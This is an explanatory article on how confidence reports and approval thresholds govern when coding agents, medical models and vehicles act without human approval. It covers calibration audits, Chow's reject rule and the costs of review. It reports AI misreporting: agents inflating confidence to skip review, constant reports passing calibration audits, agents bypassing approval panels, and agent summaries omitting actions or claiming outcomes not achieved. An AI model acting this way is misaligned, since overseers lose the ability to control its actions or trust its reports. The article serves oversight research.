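# Approval thresholds and autonomy in coding agents, medical AI and automated vehicles

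## How a confidence report decides who acts

Software that acts on someone's behalf needs a rule for when it may act alone and when a person must approve first. One such rule uses a confidence report, the probability the system gives that a proposed action, or the finding behind it, is right. The system acts if the report is at or above a fixed value, called the approval threshold, and otherwise refers the case to a person. The system's autonomy is the share of actions that go ahead without a person's prior approval.

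*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026), a mostly theoretical paper on such systems, gives three illustrations. A coding agent, a language model that edits and runs code, reports that it is "92% confident" in a refactoring (a rewrite that should leave the program's behaviour unchanged) before committing it. A medical system reports a malignancy probability of 0.73 before recommending a biopsy. An autonomous vehicle reports 0.96 confidence that a lane change is safe before making it.

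These examples are illustrations, not readings from products, and deployed systems often work differently. Many approval rules don't use the system's stated confidence. They depend on the type of action (reading a file may go ahead, deleting one may not), on physical margins such as the gap to the next car, or on a separate checker. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a mode of the coding agent in which a classifier screens each command and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The decision depends on what the command would do, not on how confident the agent is in it. But someone still has to decide how suspicious a command must look before the classifier blocks it, so most of the questions about confidence thresholds apply here too.

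### From proposal to outcome

In the refactoring example, the agent works in some context (a repository, a request) and proposes an action. That action has a true probability of success, p, which the people overseeing the agent can't observe. They get the agent's report, r, which here is 0.92. In Lovén and colleagues' model, an approval function q turns the report into a probability q(r) that the action goes ahead. The simplest version is a step function, where q(r) is 1 if r is at or above the threshold and 0 if it is below. A threshold of 0.90 would let the refactoring go in, while 0.95 would send it to a developer first. Once the action has succeeded or failed, the report can be scored against the outcome for the first time.

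So the arrangement works only as well as r approximates p, and r is reported by the same agent whose permission to act depends on it. Lovén and colleagues prove that this weakness is structural. If training rewards an agent both for acting alone and for reporting accurately, the policy that earns the most reward overstates confidence on tasks below the threshold whenever the reward for acting exceeds the penalty for misreporting.

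A modest feature on GitHub, the code-hosting platform, closely matches this arrangement. In July 2026 GitHub (2026) announced a public preview in which agents that sort issues (the bug reports and requests filed on a project) rate each change they propose as high, medium or low confidence. Suppose an agent proposes to close an issue and rates the change medium. According to GitHub's *About rationale, confidence, and approvals for issues*, the default setting lets only high-confidence changes through, so the closure waits. The proposal then sits in a panel on the issue, with the agent's rationale and rating, until a maintainer accepts or declines it, according to GitHub's *Managing rationale, confidence, and approvals for issues*. If the rating had been high, the issue would have closed at once and the rationale would have gone on record.

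The feature covers labels, fields, issue types, assignees and closing issues, but not pushing code. GitHub calls approvals "a workflow convenience, not a security control", because an agent with permission to edit issues can bypass the panel, and its threshold, by applying a change directly.

### What the number is a probability of

The 92% and the 0.96 appear to be probabilities that an action will succeed, whereas the 0.73 is a probability that a patient has cancer. This difference matters when someone sets a threshold. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) discusses a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. A commonly recommended threshold for choosing advanced over conservative surgery is 10%, because failing to operate properly on a cancer is far worse than operating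 too extensively on a benign tumour. Anyone who read a result of 0.10 as "10% confident that advanced surgery is right" would reject advanced surgery when the threshold calls for it. Similarly, a result of 0.02 is a fairly confident all-clear if it comes from a cancer model, but a forecast of near-certain failure if it comes from a coding agent.

In Lovén and colleagues' model, the report is the probability that the action will succeed. To apply this to the biopsy example, someone must first define a successful biopsy recommendation, since a biopsy that finds nothing may well have been the right decision.

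If the car's 0.96 were a calibrated probability that a lane change ends safely, four in every hundred lane changes would end unsafely, which is far too many for a car on the road. The figure makes more sense as a score on some internal scale. Roboticists do use "confidence" to mean more than a probability. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) defines machine self-confidence as an agent's assessment of its own competence for a task, measured against a standard that a human evaluator sets. The paper splits it into five indicators: the expected outcome, the quality of the agent's planning algorithm, the validity of its model of the world, its fit with what the user wants, and its past experience. The underlying idea comes from engineering design, where confidence grows with the safety margin and shrinks with uncertainty. An agent could score well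 on one indicator and badly on another, and a single probability would not show the difference.

Some confidence scores only look like probabilities. Lovén and colleagues first asked a small language model to state its confidence in its answers. Among the answers that their procedure selected, 93% came with a stated confidence of 1.0 and the rest with 0.95, whether the answer was right or wrong. They then switched to a computed score, the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model had assigned to each token (word fragment) of its output. This score lies between 0 and 1 and may well rise and fall with correctness. But it directly measures how predictable the text was to the model, including the formatting, so answers that score 0.8 may not be right 80% of the time.

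Coarse confidence labels can also be hard to turn into an approval rule. Devin, Cognition's coding agent, rates tasks green, yellow or red. Cognition says green means Devin can do the task alone, yellow means it has questions first, and red means the task is better given to a human engineer. Cognition's *Devin 2.1* (2025) reports that green sessions were twice as likely as red ones to end with a change merged into the project's code. This is the company's own figure, and it gives only the ratio, so the success rates could be 80% and 40%, or 20% and 10%. A sensible approval rule would let green tasks run alone in the first case and probably not in the second.

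### Calibration and discrimination

A system's confidence reports are calibrated when they match observed frequencies. *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* (2026) explains that about seven in ten patients whom a calibrated model puts at 70% risk go on to have the outcome. Calibration can only be judged over many cases. In the opening example of *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), a coding agent gave a patch a 92% chance of success and the patch failed. That failure alone doesn't show whether the agent was calibrated, because even with perfect calibration, about eight in a hundred such patches would fail.

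Discrimination is the ability to give higher scores to cases that succeed than to cases that fail (or, in medicine, to patients with the disease than to patients without it). The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

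A system can have either property without the other. For example, three systems might report on the same ten code changes, six of them right and four wrong.

| System | Reports on the six right changes | Reports on the four wrong changes | Average report | AUROC | With a threshold of 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | all 0.60 | all 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | none goes ahead alone |
| Inflated | all 0.99 | all 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.00 | all ten go ahead, four of them wrong |
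| Graded | four at 0.80, two at 0.40 | one at 0.80, three at 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.71 | five go ahead, one of them wrong |

The Flat system is perfectly calibrated because it reports 0.60 every time and is right six times in ten. But its reports are useless for deciding which changes need review, since any threshold either passes all ten or stops all ten. The Inflated system ranks the changes perfectly, but its average report exceeds its success rate by 37 percentage points, which is called overconfidence. A developer who trusted its figures and set the threshold at 0.90 would let every error through. After seeing the outcomes, the developer could raise the threshold to 0.97 and pass exactly the six right changes. Collecting outcomes can therefore correct for bad numbers when the ranking is good, but it can't make the Flat system's identical reports distinguish right changes from wrong ones.

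A model can rank cases perfectly and still give badly wrong probabilities. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) illustrates this with scores that are all close to one half, slightly above it for every positive case and slightly below it for every negative one. In a more alarming example from Van Calster and colleagues, dividing every probability from the ovarian tumour model by 100 leaves its AUROC unchanged, but a woman almost certain to have cancer would then fall below the threshold for advanced surgery.

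Someone auditing an approval rule should worry most about the Flat system, because it passes standard calibration audits. These audits group reports by value and compare each group with its success rate. Lovén and colleagues point out that this method can't distinguish an agent that reports lower confidence in its doubtful actions from one that reports its average success rate every time. If that average clears the threshold, the second agent takes every action without approval and still has a perfect calibration record. Lovén and colleagues therefore require each report to equal that action's own chance of success. This is the right standard for an approval rule, but it is hard to check because each action usually happens only once.

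### When the person gets to object

Human approval can take several forms. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) reproduces a ten-step scale of automation, adapted from the human-factors researcher Raja Parasuraman and colleagues. Three neighbouring steps on the scale differ in what happens when the reviewer doesn't respond. Under prior approval, the computer executes its suggestion only if the human approves, so without a response nothing happens. Under a right of veto, the human has a limited time to object, and the computer executes if no veto comes. Under later review, the computer executes first and then informs the human.

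The 2025 announcement said that Devin would wait for approval when unsure of its plan and proceed otherwise. Cognition's *Interactive Planning* describes a default based on time instead. After proposing a plan, Devin waits thirty seconds for feedback and then proceeds, unless the developer has chosen "Wait for my approval". Under this default, a developer who is away from the screen and doesn't respond has, in effect, consented.

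*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on security work by AI systems, attaches conditions to each form. It allows action under a right of veto only within a pre-agreed set of reversible actions with bounded consequences, and a person must audit a sample afterwards. That seems right in general: a wrong label on an issue takes a click to undo, a biopsy can't be undone, and a veto over a lane change is limited by the few seconds available to use it. For prior approval, the paper says reviewers should see the evidence and the uncertainty and form a judgement before they see the machine's recommendation, which few interfaces allow. This is meant to counter automation bias, the tendency of reviewers to accept a machine's proposal even when it is wrong. GitHub's panel shows the proposed change, the rationale and the confidence rating together.

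Anyone who reviews an agent's work afterwards needs the log or the changed files, because the agent's own summary is a poor record. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) found that such reports mention about 9% of the actions the agents executed. Most of the unsupported claims it found described an outcome when the agent had not taken the action that would have produced it.

### What a stricter threshold costs

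In the Graded system, a threshold of 0.30 lets all ten changes go ahead without review, and four of them are wrong. At 0.70, a person reviews five changes, two of which are right, and one wrong change goes ahead unreviewed. At 0.90, a person reviews all ten. Raising the threshold lets fewer errors through, but it delays the work and takes more of the reviewer's time, some of it spent on changes that were right.

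The textbook trade-off assumes that reviewers catch the errors they see, but evidence from coding agents suggests they often don't. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who are asked to approve every command stop paying close attention. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. In its experiment with 1,053 paid testers, one prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while a separate checker blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic published these numbers to justify making the checker the default. The testers also worked in a test environment, with no code of their own to lose, so real developers may well do better. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which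 ought to have made them more careful.

Suppose the reviewer of the ten invented changes did no better than those testers. Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 would then double the reviews from five to ten and show the reviewer one more error, which they would catch about one time in seven. If the extra prompts also made the reviewer less attentive to the other errors, the stricter threshold could let more errors through than the looser one. The frequency of prompts may not be the only thing that matters, since the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, though plans may deserve rejection more often than single commands do.

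Setting a threshold is therefore a decision about people as much as about the system's accuracy. The right threshold depends on the payoffs of a success, a review and a failure. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) uses these three payoffs to derive the success probability at which acting alone and handing the task over have the same expected payoff.

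## Setting the threshold from the costs of error and review

*The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* writes the overseer's three payoffs as u_s for a success, u_f for a failure and u_d for an action held back. An action with probability p of success is therefore worth p × u_s + (1 − p) × u_f on average if it goes ahead, and u_d if it doesn't. The two are equal at the break-even probability:

p = (u_d − u_f) / (u_s − u_f)

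Above this value, acting alone is worth more than withholding approval.

Suppose a successful refactoring gains 1 unit, a failed one loses 19, and a withheld one is worth nothing. The break-even probability is then (0 + 19) / (1 + 19), or 0.95, because it takes nineteen successes to make up for one failure. An agent that correctly reports 92% confidence should not go ahead, because the expected value is 0.92 − 0.08 × 19, or −0.60. Multiplying all three payoffs by a thousand does not change the break-even probability. When a withheld action is worth nothing, the overseer only has to judge how many successes would make up for one failure, which is easier than judging how confident the agent ought to be.

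Most of the difficulty is in choosing u_d, the value of what happens when approval is withheld. Setting it to zero assumes that nothing happens, but usually a person takes over. If a developer does the refactoring instead, and 0.6 units of value remain after paying for their time, the threshold rises to 0.98. If withholding approval leaves a serious bug in place, with a loss of 3 units, the threshold falls to 0.80. It can fall much further when failing to act is the more harmful mistake, as when a biopsy is recommended at a 2% chance of cancer.

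### Chow's reject option

Engineers worked on the same problem long before coding agents existed. Chow (1957) studied machines that read characters and could reject a character instead of guessing. Chow assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, and used them to derive the best recognition system. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) gave the best rejection rule, now known as Chow's rule.

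*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two classes. An error costs 1 and a rejection costs c, where c is below one half. The machine picks the positive class if its probability is above 1 − c, picks the negative class if that probability is below c, and otherwise rejects the case. This is because the expected cost of an answer is the probability that it is wrong, while a rejection always costs c. Putting u_s = 0, u_f = −1 and u_d = −c into the break-even formula gives the same upper threshold, 1 − c.

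If c is 0.2, any probability above 0.8 is enough to act without review, whether the true figure is 0.88 or 0.96. So an approval rule needs accurate reports only near its threshold. With a threshold of 0.95, an agent that reports 0.3 when it should report 0.6 does no harm, because the action is reviewed either way, but one that reports 0.96 when it should report 0.90 skips a review that the rule requires.

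The analogy with agents is imperfect. When there are only two classes, the machine can decide without review if its probability for one class is either very high or very low, because a low probability for one is a high probability for the other. A coding agent that is 3% confident in its patch can't act on that low confidence in the same way, because knowing that a patch is probably wrong doesn't identify a correct one.

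Chow's 1970 paper also showed that the error rate can be calculated from the rejection rate alone, without checking any outcomes. Suppose an overseer lowers the threshold from 0.95 to 0.94, and another 3% of all cases go through. Each of those cases has a 5% to 6% chance of being wrong, so they add errors in about 0.17% of all cases. Adding up the errors from each such step gives the total error rate.

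Setting the threshold this way only works if the probabilities are right. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out that Chow assumed complete knowledge of them, which is rarely available in real problems. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes. An agent could similarly have a separate threshold for each type of action. If its reported probabilities are ten percentage points too high for database migrations but accurate for documentation, a true threshold of 0.88 means requiring a reported probability of 0.98 for migrations and 0.88 for documentation.

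Selective prediction, a closely related approach, often starts from a target instead of an estimate of the cost of errors. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) describes the part of the system that rejects cases as trading coverage against performance on the accepted cases. Coverage is the share of cases the machine handles itself, which for an agent is its autonomy. A designer can set a maximum error rate and let the machine handle as many cases as that limit allows.

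A cap on the error rate is easy to explain to an auditor, but it can hide bad decisions. Suppose an agent takes 90 actions that each have a true probability of 0.999 of being correct, and ten that each have a true probability of 0.90. It should make about 1.1 errors in the hundred actions, well under a 2% cap, because the 90 safer actions keep the average low. But if a correct action is worth 1, an error −19 and deferring to review 0, each of the ten doubtful actions loses one unit on average.

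### When reviewers miss errors

Chow's rule gives every rejection a fixed cost, whatever happens to the case afterwards. But a reviewer may approve a wrong action. Let c now be the cost of a review in dollars, L the loss when an error goes through, and d the share of wrong actions that the reviewer catches. Assume for now that the reviewer never rejects a right action.

Acting alone then costs (1 − p) × L on average. Review costs c + (1 − p) × (1 − d) × L, since every review has to be paid for and some errors still get past it. Acting alone is cheaper when:

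p > 1 − c/(dL)

With a perfect reviewer, d is 1 and this reduces to Chow's rule, with the cost of a rejection expressed as a fraction of the loss. The table shows the threshold when a review costs $2 and an error costs $1,000.

| Share of errors the reviewer catches | Threshold for acting alone | Chance of failure at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.998 | 1 in 500 |
| 90% | 0.998 | 1 in 450 |
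| 50% | 0.996 | 1 in 250 |
| 13.6% | 0.985 | 1 in 68 |
| 5% | 0.960 | 1 in 25 |

The 13.6% is the catch rate of the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment. A review is worth only the losses it prevents, or d × (1 − p) × L, and a weak reviewer prevents fewer of them for the same $2. With reviewers like these testers, the agent should therefore act alone at more than six times the failure risk that would be acceptable with reviewers who catch 90%, even though poor oversight might seem to call for more caution.

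The formula compares acting alone with the available review, and both may be bad options. For an action with a 99% chance of success, acting alone costs $10 on average. Sending it to a reviewer who catches 13.6% of errors costs $10.64, and sending it to one who catches 90% costs $3. An organisation with the weaker reviewer would save 64 cents per action by dropping review, but $7.64 by raising the catch rate to 90%. It could pay up to $9 for each review at that higher rate and still do no worse than letting the agent act alone. So when the catch rate is low, I think improving the review is usually the first option to consider, whether through fewer prompts, better evidence for the reviewer, or an automated checker.

 

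Companies can also abuse the calculation. It justifies more autonomy when reviewers are less attentive, so a company that wants to remove approvals has little reason to improve the reviews.

The formula also treats the catch rate as fixed, when it probably falls as the number of reviews grows. For example, a reviewer might see 50 actions a day, each with a 3% chance of being wrong, and catch half the errors. A stricter threshold adds ten actions, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, and the extra load lowers the catch rate to 45%. The ten new reviews prevent $45 of losses and cost $20, but the reviewer now misses more errors among the original 50, which costs another $75. The stricter threshold therefore loses $50 a day overall. Where reviewers are scarce, as with the remote workers who assist driverless cars, the cost of a review also includes losses from delaying other cases.

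### Wrongful rejections, delay and irreversible actions

Reviewers also reject actions that were right. Let w be the share of right actions that the reviewer rejects, and V the value lost each time. Acting alone is then better when:

p > (dL − c) / (dL + wV)

If a reviewer catches 90% of errors but rejects 5% of correct actions worth $50 each, the threshold drops from 0.998 to 0.995, which raises the acceptable chance of failure from 1 in 450 to 1 in 200.

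Delay adds to the cost of each review. If waiting for an answer holds up $8 of work, the $2 review costs $10 in total, and the threshold (without wrongful rejections) falls to 0.989. In a moving car, the chance to change lanes can disappear during the wait because the gap closes.

*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) gives separate weights to interrupting the user, asking a question, executing wrongly or having to roll back, and intruding on privacy. The agent can stay silent, ask, assist or act. Assisting means offering something the user can reject, which is a useful middle option. A drafted email, for example, saves most of the work, and the user can still decide not to send it. If authorisation is unclear, the agent may ask for it but may not execute, regardless of these weights.

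Irreversibility mainly affects L. If someone can undo an action, the loss is the cost of undoing it plus whatever damage occurs before anyone notices. If nobody can, the loss is the full damage. With a $2 review that catches 90% of errors, the threshold varies enormously:

| Action | Loss if wrong | Threshold for acting alone |
|---|---|---|
| Putting the wrong label on an issue | $1 | none: review never pays |
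| Deleting a file that has a backup | $20 | 0.889 |
| Breaking a feature that customers use | $1,000 | 0.998 |
| Deleting data that has no backup | $20,000 | 0.9999 |

No single threshold suits all four. A threshold of 0.998 would send most labels to a reviewer, spending $2 each time to save at most 90 cents. It would also let the agent delete irreplaceable data at a 0.2% risk of error, where the expected loss is $40 and a $2 review would prevent $36 of it. Research on rejection allows for this. In *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), the cost of rejecting a case depends on the case, so the threshold does too.

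Even a separate threshold may be of little use for the most dangerous actions. To show with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than once in 10,000 deletions, an overseer would need a record of about 30,000 deletions without a failure. Few organisations will ever have such a record, which is a good reason to always require approval for these actions.

### An experiment with simulated deliveries

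In an earlier experiment described by Israelsen and colleagues, 255 participants recruited through the online task marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk made this decision themselves. They supervised a simulated delivery vehicle that had to reach its destination without being caught by a pursuer. For each randomly generated map, they could authorise the delivery or cancel it. The payoffs had the same structure as the break-even formula, with a reward for a completed delivery, a heavy penalty for a capture and a light penalty for cancelling.

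Each group of participants saw the vehicle's report on the expected outcome, its report on the quality of its planning algorithm, both, or neither. The group that saw both performed significantly better than the others, completing more deliveries on average. This makes sense, because a forecast of the outcome can only be trusted if the plan behind it is sound. This group also trusted the vehicle slightly more. The researchers took the small increase as a sign that participants were responding to the vehicle's actual performance, not merely to the presence of a report.

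A follow-up study compared real reports with randomly generated ones and found similar results, which makes it less likely that any report would have helped regardless of its content. The summary gives no effect size for performance, and completed deliveries could also rise if people authorised more runs. The reports came from simulations of the vehicle's own plan, so the benefit may not carry over to a language model that outputs a percentage without running such simulations.

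### Learning the boundary from feedback

All these calculations require someone to estimate the costs. Several recent proposals would instead have the system learn the approval threshold from what supervisors do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) suggests training small models on a user's past approvals and denials, so that the system interrupts the user less often over time. Unlike clicking "always allow", which permanently approves one action, a learned preference can extend to similar actions and fade with age. In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) also propose that an agent earn autonomy, by learning the working methods of the person who directs it.

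Ou (2026), in *Progressive Autonomy as Preference Learning*, works out such a rule in detail. The system estimates the probability that the supervisor would approve a proposed action in its context. Much like Chow's rule, it allows the action if the estimate is above an upper threshold, blocks it if the estimate is below a lower one, and asks the supervisor otherwise. The estimate comes from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assumes similar inputs have similar outputs. Letting the agent write files in one folder therefore raises the estimate for writing in a similar folder, and refusing a database command that deletes a table lowers the estimate for one that empties a table. Recent decisions count for more than old ones, and the system starts by asking about unfamiliar tools.

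Ou tested this only in simulation, with an artificial supervisor whose tolerance for risk changed abruptly halfway through. Each run had 1,500 decisions involving 18 tools. In the validation phase, the system decided 68% of cases itself, and 97.3% of those decisions matched the simulated supervisor's true preferences. Over the validation and test phases, it asked the supervisor 508 times, compared with 940 if it had asked about every action. It still fell well short of the 85–90% automatic approval that Ou describes as the target.

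With the same number of questions, choosing cases at random gave slightly better accuracy than asking about the most uncertain ones (78.4% against 76.5%), even though asking about uncertain cases should have been an efficient way to learn. Ou attributes this to the system no longer asking about a type of action once it becomes confident about it, so it doesn't detect later changes in the supervisor's tolerance. Occasional random checks on actions that would normally go through might help it detect them.

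A more basic problem is that the system learns what people approve, which isn't the same as what succeeds. Ou's artificial supervisor never gets tired, but a real one may. If a real supervisor approves nearly everything, including most of the dangerous commands, the system will learn to treat dangerous commands as acceptable and stop requesting approval for them.

Dixon's (2026) *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* relies on evidence about the AI's reliability instead of a supervisor's approvals. It deals with investment, where authority can be divided by making the final decision a weighted average of the AI's recommendation and that of an independently validated process. This wouldn't work for a biopsy or a lane change, which can't be partly done. The policy adjusts the AI's weight over time, taking account of uncertainty, possible losses and the cost of intervening.

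Dixon compared the policy with five simpler ones, including a confidence threshold, on simulated markets. Dixon's policy scored best in three of four scenarios. In the fourth, where the AI was persistently poor, a simple rule that pulled decisions back towards the validated process did better. The confidence threshold tied with Dixon's policy for the best average rank on risk-adjusted returns, but ranked much lower on a "governance" score that penalises giving the AI authority when risk is high. Dixon's lead on that score is not very surprising, because the policy was designed around that kind of objective.

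Dixon also replayed historical market data with stored AI outputs, altered to make the AI more or less reliable. Compared with using the AI alone, the policy raised the Sharpe ratio (return per unit of risk) from 0.83 to 0.99 when the AI was unreliable, but lowered it from 1.56 to 0.39 when the AI was highly reliable. In another test, Dixon improved the quality of the AI's evidence. The policy raised the AI's weight from 0.26 to 0.76 as intended, but the Sharpe ratio fell from 1.54 to −0.08. Dixon presents the replay as a test of whether the policy behaves as designed, not of whether it makes money. Even so, these results make it hard to recommend this way of delegating authority.

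Changing only the AI's reported confidence did not affect how much authority it received. This is largely by design, because the policy's objective doesn't reward reported confidence. An organisation that wants to delegate this way needs a record of how the AI's past outputs compared with actual outcomes.

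## Checking whether reported confidence is right

To check a system's reported confidence, an overseer has to define what counts as success, then log each report before the action runs, sample some cases, compare the reports with the outcomes, and respond to any gap, in that order. The definition has to come first because an overseer who chooses it after seeing the results can make almost any system look calibrated.

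### Defining success and logging the report

A refactoring might count as right if the tests pass, if a maintainer merges it, or if nobody has to revert it within thirty days. The same agent could be right 96% of the time by the first definition and 85% by the last. The definition should match the loss the threshold is meant to prevent. It also needs a deadline for judging each change, since people running a monthly audit can't wait six months for bugs to surface.

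Errors in a benchmark's answer key can make a well-calibrated system look overconfident. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested language models on a benchmark of simulated customer service tasks. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks. Calibration scores were noticeably better on the other 26 than on all 50, because a faulty answer key can mark an agent's confident, correct solution as wrong.

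The labels used to check a system's confidence may be a stand-in for what matters. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* gives the example of using the cost of someone's care to estimate how much care they need, and recommends documenting who chose each label and how. If another model does the labelling, it may favour a particular writing style. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) prefers deterministic checks where possible, or human judges who don't know which system produced the work. A larger sample can't fix a bad judge, because it only measures the wrong thing more precisely. In data analysis, often nobody knows the right answer. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, 2026) shuffles the data to destroy any real relationship and tests whether the agent still claims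 to find one.

The overseer also has to record whether a reported confidence covers one step or the whole task. Twenty independent steps, each with a 96% chance of success, all succeed only 44% of the time. But steps are rarely independent. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives a two-step example in which a single coin toss decides both steps. The task succeeds half the time if both steps succeed on heads, and never if the first succeeds on heads and the second on tails. Reporting 0.5 at each step is perfectly calibrated in both cases, but multiplying the two reports gives 0.25, which is wrong in both.

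Rabanser and colleagues, like many researchers, asked agents for their confidence after the work was finished. By then, an agent whose tests have failed can lower its confidence, but an approval rule needs the figure before the agent acts. The log should therefore record the original confidence report, when it was made, the type of action, the system version and whether a person reviewed the action.

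### Three measures on twenty code changes

Suppose an agent has made twenty code changes, and the overseer groups them by reported confidence.

| Reported confidence | Changes | Right | Success rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 10 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.15 too high |
| 0.70 | 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.10 too low |
| 0.40 | 5 | 2 | 0.40 | none |

A reliability diagram plots each group's success rate against its reported confidence. Calibrated groups lie on the diagonal. Here the first group falls below it, the second above it and the third on it. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) points out that the diagram does not show how many cases each group contains, so a point based on five changes looks as reliable as one based on five thousand.

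Expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number by averaging the gaps, weighted by the size of each group:

ECE = (10/20) × 0.15 + (5/20) × 0.10 + (5/20) × 0 = 0.10

The agent's average reported confidence is 0.75 and its success rate is 0.70, so it is overconfident by 0.05 on average. The ECE is higher because it counts gaps in both directions, which partly cancel in the plain average. For an approval rule with a threshold of 0.90, the relevant figure is the first group's gap of 0.15, because only that group goes ahead without review.

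ECE also depends on the grouping. If the overseer used two groups, above and below 0.5, the first two rows would merge and the ECE would fall to 0.05 even though the agent hadn't changed. Lin and colleagues note that such choices can change which of several methods looks best. An overseer should therefore fix the groups in advance, with a boundary at the approval threshold.

The Brier score measures accuracy without grouping the reports. It is the average squared difference between the reported confidence and the outcome, with 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so lower is better. A correct change reported at 0.95 adds 0.05², or 0.0025, to the total before averaging, and a wrong one adds 0.95², or about 0.90. The average over all twenty changes is 0.194.

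An agent that reported 0.70 every time would have an ECE of zero on the same changes but a worse Brier score, 0.210, because the Brier score depends on discrimination (separating easy cases from hard ones) as well as calibration. A standard decomposition, which Lin and colleagues credit to Murphy, splits the score into a miscalibration term (0.014 for the first agent), minus a discrimination term (0.030), plus a term that depends only on the overall success rate (0.210). The first agent has the better score because its discrimination lowers the score by more than its miscalibration raises it.

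### How many cases an audit needs

An agent that is right 95% of the time has about a 9% chance of getting eight or fewer of ten changes right, so the first row of the table is weak evidence of overconfidence.

Suppose the overseer wants to tell a system that is right 96% of the time, as it claims, from one that is right only 90% of the time. The overseer accepts a 5% chance of wrongly accusing the first and a 5% chance of missing the second. The usual approximation is:

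n = [1.645 × (√(0.96 × 0.04) + √(0.90 × 0.10)) / 0.06]² ≈ 185

The 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that leaves 5% in one tail, and the 0.06 is the gap between the two rates. In 185 cases, the first system would fail about seven times on average and the second about eighteen or nineteen, so the dividing line is about twelve failures.

The system must have reported confidence near 96% in all 185 cases, and someone has to establish the outcome of each. If the overseer audits 5% of the actions that go ahead without review at that confidence level, collecting 185 cases takes about 3,700 such actions. A busy coding agent might produce that many in days, but a small clinic could take years.

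Smaller gaps take many more cases to detect. Telling 93% from 96% takes about 610. Lovén and colleagues prove that the number of cases needed generally grows with the inverse square of the gap. Their formula for a sample that is always large enough gives about 1,660 cases for 90% against 96%. This is much higher than 185 because the formula doesn't account for success rates near 1 varying less from sample to sample. Claims of certainty are easier to test because one failure disproves a claim of 100%, and a system that is right 90% of the time has a 95% chance of failing at least once in 29 cases.

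These figures also assume that the cases are independent. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) counts prompts instead of answers when testing a language model's confidence, because answers to the same prompt often share a mistake. An agent's edits within one task often do too. If each task has five edits whose outcomes have a correlation of 0.5, the overseer needs about 555 edits, three times as many as if the outcomes were independent.

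Certifying a very low failure rate requires far more cases. If there are no failures in n cases, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, which comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains this as the "rule of 3" in drug safety. The previous section used this rule to get its figure of about 30,000 deletions without a failure for a limit of 1 in 10,000. With one failure, the same limit requires about 47,000 deletions. If only 5% of actions are audited, auditing 30,000 takes 600,000 actions, even with no failures. The rule also applies to subgroups. If only 3,000 of the 30,000 deletions were in customer databases, the overseer could only rule out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000 for those databases.

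### How a constant report passes the audit

Suppose half of an agent's tasks are documentation changes, which succeed 99% of the time, and half are database migrations, which succeed 81% of the time. The agent reports 90% confidence on every task. Since 90% of its tasks succeed overall, it passes a calibration audit, as the Flat system in the first section would, with a single point on the diagonal of the reliability diagram and an ECE of zero.

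A constant report is a problem when it is used to decide which actions to allow. With the payoffs from the earlier refactoring example (1 for a success, −19 for a failure, 0 for a withheld action), the threshold is 0.95. The best policy is to allow the documentation changes and withhold the migrations, which gains an average of 0.40 per task. No threshold on a constant report can separate the two. A threshold of 0.90 or less allows everything and loses an average of 1 unit per task, while a higher one withholds everything and gains nothing.

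The constant report has a Brier score of 0.090, only slightly worse than the 0.082 for an agent that correctly reports 99% and 81%. An overseer who saw only the 0.090 would have no reason to suspect that a better report was possible.

An auditor can catch wrong confidence reports by comparing them with outcomes separately for each type of task. About 160 migrations are enough to tell an 81% success rate from a claimed 90%. Dey and colleagues give a similar example, in which a model always reports 0.8 and gets one answer in five wrong, always by confusing minutes with hours. They also propose a statistical test for such patterns across many features at once. The test can find only errors linked to the features the auditor gives it, so there is good reason to log more about each action than its type.

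In a test environment, the overseer can also have the agent repeat the same task many times to estimate its chance of success, then compare that estimate with the agent's reported confidence. This seems worth the extra effort because better calibration does not guarantee better discrimination. On one of the two benchmarks that Rabanser and colleagues used, recent models had improved in calibration but not in discrimination.

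### Outcomes that nobody sees

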